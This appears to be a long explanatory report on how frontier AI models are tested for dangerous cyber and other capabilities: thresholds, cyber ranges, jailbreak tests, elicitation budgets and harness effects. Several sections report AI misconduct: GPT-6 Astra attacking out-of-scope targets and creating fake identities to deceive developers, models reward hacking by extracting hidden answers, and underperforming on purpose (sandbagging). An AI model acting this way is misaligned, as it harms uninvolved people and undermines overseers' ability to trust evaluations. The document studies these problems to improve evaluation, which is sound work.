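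Even a test on real systems may not match the threshold. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model, which OpenAI released to vetted customers in November 2026, helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. This is strong evidence of skill, but the Critical definition requires success in many critical systems without human intervention. The exploits were all for one piece of software, and people took part in the work, so the count alone would not establish that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

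Finally, a threshold can be so vague that no result clearly crosses it. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and noted that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold for cybersecurity "sounds pretty vague" and that a model could give people a massive boost without "automating" anything. The critic also considered the Critical threshold extremely high.

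A threshold with a number in it can still be hard to test. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if, among other conditions, AI capabilities are progressing at twice the expected rate and automation is a plausible cause. But nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI, and the company has said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Before testing begins, a developer can check for this problem by describing a hypothetical result that would cross the threshold and asking outside experts whether they agree. If they can't agree, real test results are unlikely to settle whether the threshold has been crossed.

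## Choosing the tests and knowing what each can show

Once a developer has a claim that a test could contradict, it has to choose the test. The cheapest tests run automatically and take days, while the most expensive need human participants and take weeks. Nobody can run the expensive tests for every model and every hazard, so testers tend to start with cheap ones and run better ones where the results worry them.

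The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, plans its work in three tiers, described in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results suggest that a model has gained a dangerous ability, testers spend one to two weeks on manual work, such as looking for better ways to draw the ability out. Large jumps in ability call for extensive probing by experts and sometimes trials with human participants, which can take several weeks.

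This order is safe only if the automated tests rarely miss a dangerous model. If a dangerous model scores low on them, evaluators don't run the later tests that would have caught it. AISI called it an open question how far results from one tier can substitute for results from the next.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

A model that breaks into a practice network once has proved that it can break into that network. If it fails ten times, it may lack the skill, or it may have run out of budget, had a broken tool or declined to try. Failures are good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed, the test ran properly, and the task was close to the real one and no harder.

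Testers need to check successes too, because a model can guess an answer or benefit from a scoring error. Even a genuine success proves the ability only under the conditions of the test. Testers can check a success by reading the record of what the model did, but the record of a failure is less useful because it doesn't contain the attempt that might have worked.

OpenAI based its finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity on working attacks the model had built, including one against a web browser and one against a hardened operating system. A few such attacks could establish that Astra had reached the threshold, but the same number of failed attempts could not have established that it hadn't.

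### Question sets

To test knowledge, testers ask the model hundreds of questions, and software scores the answers. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but a model that guesses among four options will get about 25 percent right. Open questions reveal more, but it is difficult to write ones with a clear correct answer. At AISI, a second language model grades answers to open questions against a rubric written by specialists, and testers calibrate that grader against human experts' scores.

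A high score shows that the model can explain the material correctly in writing, but not that a reader could act on the explanation. A low score can be more useful, because a model that gets basic questions wrong is unlikely to be able to guide someone through a difficult experiment. This applies only if the model tried to answer. The wording of a question can also affect the score, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends asking for the same knowledge in several ways.

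Question sets take days to run and can cover many subjects. AISI uses them to decide where to look more closely and advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

### Automated agent tasks

Agent tasks require the model to do something rather than describe it. The harness gives the model tools and a goal, and software checks whether it reached the goal. In cybersecurity, most of these tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, which are easy to score because the model either finds a hidden piece of text or doesn't. AISI sorts its exercises into four levels, from those for people with some technical knowledge to those for experts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73 percent of attempts at expert tasks in April 2026. No model had completed an expert task before April 2025.

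A high score shows that the model can apply a skill without human help, but not that it can combine many skills in a long attack. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, lists further weaknesses of these exercises, including their limited complexity and their lack of the monitoring a real defender would have. AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. A low score may also result from a small budget or a poor harness.

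The tests finish within days, but measuring their difficulty takes longer. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that it timed human experts on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A claim that a model can do "eight hours of expert work" may therefore depend on an expert's estimate of how long the work takes.

### Expert probing

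Specialists can also question a model directly, a practice known as red teaming. AISI does this in two ways. In scenario-based probing, experts ask the model for help with defined steps of a plan, such as one to commit a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they start with a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model can advance it. The experts then judge how useful the help was.

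An expert probing a model can follow up on vague answers, and so can uncover help that a fixed set of questions misses. If the expert gets useful help, that shows the model can help someone who knows what to ask for, but a novice might not ask the right follow-up question or notice a wrong answer. When the threat model concerns novices, AISI suggests using prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems.

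If experts probe a model and get nothing useful from it, that result depends heavily on their skill and the time they had. Probing usually covers few areas, and AISI's testers usually try each scenario only once, so a single failed attempt could be bad luck. Limited probing fits into one or two weeks, but a full exercise can take several.

### Simulated networks and "The Last Ones"

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. Real attacks require dozens of steps across several machines, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to complete the full sequence. Testers record how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the end.

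AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small company's network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. The model starts with access to the network. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Much of that difference comes from the three complete runs, since the other seven averaged about 18 steps. An average can therefore make two models look fairly similar when only one can carry out the full attack.

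In May AISI tested a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Because results can change between checkpoints, an early test may understate the capabilities of a later version that a developer releases under the same name.

These successes show that Mythos Preview can attack a small, weakly defended network once it has access, but not whether it could attack a well-defended one. The range had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm.

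A second range, "Cooling Tower", tests attacks on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview could not finish it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was only weak evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

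A range costs little to run. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85, according to The Decoder, so ten runs would cost around $850. Building a range takes much longer than running one. AISI spent five months on a later range, "Zero Energy", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

### Tests of safeguards

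To test safeguards, testers leave them switched on and try to get harmful help from the model. One measure is how long attackers need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that this time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

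A quick bypass proves that the safeguards are weak, but a slow one shows only how long these particular attackers needed with the methods they had. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an attacker with the right software may need much less time than human testers did. Developers also repeat old attacks to check that known weaknesses have been fixed. OpenAI checked that Astra resisted jailbreaks found in earlier testing, and ran new rounds of automated attacks to look for other weaknesses.

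Testers can also give up too soon. In July 2025, a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two flaws but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it found a way past those protections, and the complete attack worked about half the time. The flaws put users' accounts at risk and did not involve mass casualties, but testers could make the same mistake when assessing safeguards against weapons. AISI's schedule allows several weeks for its most thorough safeguard assessments.

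### Tests of unprompted conduct and the Astra test

A model may also do harm that nobody requested. Testers check for this by giving the model an ordinary task along with an opportunity to misbehave, and counting how often it misbehaves. The score measures what the model tends to do, so a capable model can score zero.

AISI ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra before its public release and reported the results on 28 September 2026. It gave the model a security task in a simulated environment, with instructions about which systems it was allowed to attack. The model could also reach other simulated targets that it was not allowed to attack. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters meant to block such activity, were off.

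Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent. GPT-5.5 completed none, but AISI gave it a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra also created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

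Misunderstood instructions can't explain all of Astra's out-of-scope actions. In some runs it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, for example because it considered the action harmless. In others, the instructions may have been less clear to it. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human contractor might have read the reply the same way, but Astra sometimes did so even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

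The difference between the models is harder to interpret because AISI counted completed attacks, and a more skilful model will complete more of the attacks it starts. Some of the rise from 6.3 to 29.2 percent could come from Astra's greater skill rather than a greater willingness to break the rules. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since AISI also found that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity than the two older models.

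The 29.2 percent figure also doesn't estimate how often Astra would do this for a customer. The public version has safeguards meant to block such attacks, and most customers don't give it security tasks with tempting targets nearby. AISI said the main limitation was that Astra may have behaved differently after detecting signs that its surroundings were simulated. AISI still thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. It had already dealt with a real case in 2026, when agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

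OpenAI's own conduct tests gave more favourable results. Its system card, the report it publishes with a model, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries". OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work. Both sets of results can be right, because a model can improve in most situations and get worse in one. A developer that tested only browsing and office work would have missed the behaviour that AISI found.

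A low score on a conduct test covers only the situations the testers thought to stage. AISI used past incidents to choose its situation, and acknowledged that finding new kinds of failure remains an unsolved problem. The runs need little human work, but people have to build a convincing simulation and then review what the model did.

### Trials with human participants

A trial with human participants measures uplift directly by comparing a group that has the model with a group that has only existing tools. Both groups attempt a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. A randomised trial assigns people to the groups by chance, so the groups should otherwise be similar.

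If the group with the model does much better, that is strong evidence that the model helps people like the participants with that task. If the groups do equally well, the model may be no help, or the participants may have lacked the time or motivation to use it properly. A malicious user would presumably be more determined than a paid volunteer. AISI recommends deciding in advance how long participants have, whether they may use the internet, what expertise they need and whether to reward good performance.

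These trials take weeks and need careful design, so AISI does not consider them practical for every hazard. But their results can make the quicker tests more useful. Suppose a trial finds that a model scoring 60 percent on a biology question set gives novices no measurable help. Testers can then be somewhat reassured when a similar model scores 55 percent, and run another trial when one scores 80 percent. This works only as long as scores on the question set continue to predict trial results. A new model might score 60 percent on the questions and still be much better than the first at explaining laboratory work to a beginner.

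### Saturation

Many hazard tests were built to rule out danger. If a model can't do even a simplified version of a dangerous task, the developer can argue that it can't do the real one. The developer can't make that argument once a model passes. But a pass doesn't show whether the model is dangerous, because the test was easier than the real task. Researchers call a test saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

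The UK government reported in December 2025 that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry. Developers can no longer use such tests to show that a model is harmless, because their models will score too high. They need evidence about practical work instead, and the government reported that models were also helping non-experts succeed at laboratory tasks they previously could not do.

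AISI's narrow cyber tasks became too easy for frontier models in the spring of 2026. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the number allowed for "The Last Ones". GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the same limit, and the sixth every time without it. AISI kept the low limit partly because, without it, success rates were too high to calculate how long a task a model could handle. The limit keeps the test useful for comparing models, but makes it worse at measuring how dangerous they are.

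The Decoder reported that by July, three months after the first complete run of "The Last Ones", GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the simulation.

AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges. "Zero Energy" simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security and, unlike "The Last Ones", no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But on 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both of those models had solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off.

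Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

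The results show how an early-warning threshold can fail. Developers hope that a model will succeed occasionally before it succeeds reliably, as Mythos Preview did on "The Last Ones", which would give them time to prepare. On "Zero Energy", OpenAI's models went from no successes to success in every completed run without an intermediate stage, so a developer that looked only at whether a model finished would have had no warning.

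Even so, the successes prove less than the perfect record suggests. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems without breaking in first, although they still had no login details. The range had automated protection on its machines but nobody watching for an attack, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that the centre thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

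Some cyber tests still have room at the top. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws in its FrontierCyber suite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None solved | None solved |

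The unsolved Elite challenges mean the suite can still measure progress, but they are weak evidence of a limit on what Astra can do. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to which challenges a model will solve. On Irregular's Atomic suite, Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score higher.

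Developers have begun to admit that their tests can no longer settle whether a model has a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did about Claude Opus 4.6's ability to automate AI research. They can then build a harder test, accept that the model may be dangerous and rely on safeguards, or let experts decide from incomplete evidence. A harder test helps, but perhaps not for long. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the "Zero Energy" network and to test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside it.

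## Finding out the most that the model can do

No model finished "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have seen every model fail and wrongly reported that none could carry out the attack.

The result of a hazard test depends on both the model and the effort that testers put into it. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. Testers can improve the instructions, add tools, allow more attempts, allow more computation per attempt, train the model further on the task, or use a version that doesn't refuse. In 2024 AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get close to what a well-motivated actor could achieve.

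### Instructions and tools

Testers usually start with the wording of the task, because changing it takes almost no effort. They can show the model a few solved examples or tell it to work step by step. Then they can give it tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such improvements on a common scale by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. If a model trained with C operations does as well with a calculator as a model trained with C′ operations does without one, the "compute-equivalent gain" from the calculator is C′/C.

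One case in the survey is Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Showing a model a few solved examples was equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase on one group of language tests and a smaller increase on others. Most of the improvements in the survey were equivalent to a more than fivefold increase.

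These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from other papers, where researchers may have chosen tests that made their new technique look better. A gain of 20 on one test also doesn't make a model equivalent to a much larger one in general, since a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else. The low cost of the improvements may matter more for safety than the exact gains. Where an improvement required further training, it typically took less than 1 percent of the computing power of the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it.

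### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and one attempt has no effect on the next. The probability that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18 percent in ten attempts and 87 percent in a hundred. A tester who tries ten times will therefore probably miss a weakness that an attacker who tries a hundred times will probably find.

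The formula applies to one task at a time, and it overestimates success when applied to an average over many tasks. If a model always solves two of a hundred tasks and never solves the other 98, its average success rate is 2 percent, and it is still 2 percent after a hundred attempts at each task. Real results usually fall between no improvement and the formula's prediction. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that a model with extra training for hacking solved 7.7 percent of a set of exercises with one attempt at each and 9.6 percent with two, where the formula would have predicted 14.8 percent.

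Extra attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, but a beginner with a hundred laboratory protocols may not know which one is right. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by letting models submit repeated answers to the same question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra submissions added 25.2 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Even the 9.3 points overstates the benefit, because a question counted as solved if any answer was right, even one the model later replaced.

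### The budget for each attempt

Testers limit the length of a run, often by capping the number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, gave six models from 2025 and early 2026 unusually large budgets on five tests. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget. Where the usual budget varies, the comparison uses the top of the range.

| Test | Subject | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Average gain, percentage points |
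|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (Hard) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

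The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose little because the usual budgets for those tests were already large. AISI's summary reports a gain of about 25 percent on the same two tests, but measures it from a budget of 1 million tokens. HealthBench scores barely rose, even though its usual budget is tiny. AISI thinks extra budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. None of these tests measures help with a biological weapon, so they are a poor guide to how much budget matters for that task.

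The size of the budget matters a great deal in hacking. AISI and Irregular both raised their limits on practice attacks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the share of tasks solved by roughly the same number of percentage points.

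AISI also estimated how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, for the best models to still complete it 80 percent of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, the limit AISI had kept on its narrow tasks, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the tasks that would show the most skill. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a limit that was harmless two years ago may now hide much of what a model can do.

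Irregular suggests choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as longer runs start to succeed, then rises when the extra tokens go into runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a reasonable estimate of what a criminal trying to save money would spend, but a government or a determined group might spend far more. To find the limit of a model's ability, testers have to keep raising the budget until the model stops solving new tasks.

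Cost is a weak reason to stop early on a single task. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost about $10 and its most expensive run cost less than $60. The total cost becomes substantial when testers run hundreds of tasks several times each.

### Further training and versions that do not refuse

Training a model further on examples of a task can improve its results more than giving it another attempt. In the *Cyber-Zero* experiment, the model initially solved 2.0 percent of the exercises with one attempt at each and 3.0 percent with two attempts. After the extra training, it solved 7.7 percent with one attempt.

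Further training can also expose an ability that a model already has but doesn't show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

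Poor examples worked less well. Models that learned from a weaker model's answers ended up better than that model but often far below their hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude. Testers can also reward the model for correct answers without giving it examples, but the model must get some answers right from the start. In the experiment, this method did badly on mathematics because the locked models rarely produced a correct answer. Testers of frontier models may face both problems at once, because nobody may be able to write good examples of a task that no human can do.

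The experiment was artificial, since the researchers had hidden the abilities themselves and knew what to look for. It might be harder to bring out the abilities of a model that was sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose.

Refusals also hide what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum describes "low-refusal models", which developers keep only for testing and which have weaker safety training and sometimes extra training in the dangerous subject. An outside tester who has only the public version must first get past its refusals.

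Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers tune their prompts or train the model on the tasks they later use to score it, the model may do well on those tasks and badly on others like them. AISI keeps one set of tasks for elicitation and another for scoring.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and scores higher by using fewer moves. It isn't a hazard test, but it gives an unusually clean example of how much the harness can change a model's score. In September 2026 the organisation behind the games published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

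The two scores also differ in how much reasoning the testers asked for. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives results at six levels of reasoning effort, and three of these are enough to separate the effects.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. Astra scored higher with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. The better runs also cost less, at about $19,000 for the score of 99.9 percent and $26,000 for the score of 62.7 percent.

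The difference is mostly in memory. On the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long games instead of dropping the early part.

OpenAI had found the same problem in July with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which lost its reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

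ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to test every company's model the same way, which makes sense for ranking them, but a hazard tester needs the higher score. OpenAI already uses both settings in its products and offers them to outside developers, so the score of 62.7 percent would have understated what an ordinary paying customer could get.

### A margin for later improvements

A test before release uses the tools and prompts available at the time, but people will keep improving them for as long as the model is available. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95 percent on ARC-AGI-3 for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 percent. The higher figure is self-reported, and the two scores may not come from the same games. If it is even roughly right, outsiders more than tripled the score without changing the model.

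Developers therefore have to set their early-warning thresholds far enough below the dangerous level to leave a margin for such gains. SB 1047's "come close" wording served the same purpose. Davidson and colleagues call the margin a "safety buffer", and their survey suggests it has to be large. Many of the improvements they studied were each worth a factor of more than 20 on at least one test. Anthropic's first policy allowed for a factor of six.

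An example with invented numbers shows how a tester could set a margin. A model completes a practice attack in 6 percent of runs with 10 million tokens, 9 percent with 20 million and 12 percent with 40 million, so each doubling adds 3 points. The developer plans to offer the model for a year and expects the price of tokens to fall to a quarter in that time. Attackers could then afford two more doublings, which would add 6 points. The tester also runs last year's model with this year's harness and finds that it scores 10 points more than it did at release. Adding the two gains gives a margin of 16 points. If the developer considers 25 percent dangerous, the model has to score below 9 percent today, so it fails with its score of 12 percent at 40 million tokens.

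Each step uses past results to predict future ones, but next year's harness may add 30 points instead of 10. Adding the gains together assumes that they neither overlap nor strengthen each other, and Davidson and colleagues could not say how much improvements help when combined. The example also leaves out further training, which might help more than everything else.

Other evidence can at least show whether a margin is far too small. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much at run time to perform equally well. So an attacker who uses 25 times as much run-time computing power as the testers did might get roughly the performance that a model with ten times the training would have shown in the test. The ratio differs between tasks,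 and beyond some point extra computing power at run time stops helping.

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can rely less on its guess about later improvements. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time and setting a date for new tests. If those tests go badly, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't take them back, so its safety margin has to cover every later improvement.

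### Whether maximal testing exaggerates the danger

Few criminals would build a harness, train a model and run a hundred attempts. A test that does all this may find abilities that ordinary misusers would never reach, and the developer may then restrict a useful model for little benefit. Ordinary users can even get less from a model than a standard test suggests. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to people who introduced themselves as uneducated. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match their effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically do.

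This objection is sound when the claim is about novices. A trial with novices can measure how many of them would succeed, which can't be inferred from a score that experts obtained with a special version of the model. The objection is also sound when repeated attempts produce one right answer among many wrong ones and the user couldn't tell which one was right.

This argument is much weaker against the claim that a model cannot do something. One skilled person can build a tool and give it to thousands of unskilled ones. The costs are often modest too. At AISI's average of $10 a run, a hundred attempts at a hacking task cost about $1,000. Some threats also involve no human misuser. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, so they were not constrained by an ordinary criminal's limited means.

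McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets, since low-budget results show what people with few resources could do with the model and high-budget results show what a well-resourced group could do. A developer can use the low-budget results to argue that casual misuse is unlikely, but it needs the high-budget results to argue that the model lacks the capability.

### Signs of weak elicitation in a report

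A reader can often tell from the report alone that the testers could have got more out of the model:

- The report gives a score without the limits on tokens, turns, time or cost. The reader can't then distinguish a weak model from a short test.
- The score was still rising when the runs hit their limit, but the report treats it as the model's ceiling. AISI avoided this mistake in April 2026 when it said that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and would probably do better with more.
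- The testers used the public version of the model, or counted refusals as failures.
- The report gives only the average for single attempts, although one success would be enough to cause the harm.
- The testers had only a few days and tried one harness, especially one that lacks features of the developer's own products.
- The testers trained the model on examples from a weaker one, or did no further training even though users will be able to.
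- The result doesn't fit with others. OpenAI became suspicious of Sol's low scores on puzzle games because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. Astra's results on the standard harness contain another oddity, since it scored 17.5 percent with low reasoning effort and 35.2 percent with none.
- The report compares models that ran on different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, set Astra's 99.9 percent against Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra had scored 62.7.

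## When the model's own conduct spoils a test

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tried in June to measure how long a programming task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model cheated so often that METR produced three estimates, the longest more than 20 times the shortest. Because the uncertainty came from the model's cheating, a larger budget or better tools would not have settled which estimate was right.

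A model can make its test score misleading by exploiting the scoring, recognising the test, performing below its ability or acting outside the test environment. Exploiting the scoring usually makes a model look more capable than it is, while underperforming makes it look less capable. Recognising the test can shift the result in either direction. Acting outside the environment can also inflate a score, but its most serious harm is to people who never agreed to take part in the test.

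### Exploiting the scoring

METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Researchers also call this reward hacking. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. A grader that checked only the final answer would have recorded a success.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, measured how often models engaged in reward hacking across 25 scenarios. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 percent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A ranking of these models by raw score could therefore partly reflect how often they cheat. METR believes that the instructions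 in the harness and the exact wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats, so the rates may differ on other tests.

In a hacking test, cheating may itself be evidence of danger. A model that finds an unknown bug in the test software has shown some of the skill the testers wanted to measure, even if it never attacked the intended target. Testers lose this evidence if they delete such runs.

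Testers look for cheating by reading transcripts, usually with software that flags suspicious ones but misses some. Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, after using a better detector. In runs where the model worked alone, this detector found three unintended solutions that the first had missed, but the correction only lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. In runs where several agents worked together, it flagged 11 solutions. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those 11 problems, the agents still got 8 right, so counting all 11 as failures would have understated what they could do.

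### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR reports a model's ability as a "50 percent time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, the horizon is different from how long the model can keep running. A model with an 11-hour horizon might finish an 11-hour task in a few minutes.

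To find the horizon, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It then fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the probability of success at a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

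METR's usual rule is to count a cheating attempt as a failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol it also tried the alternatives.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

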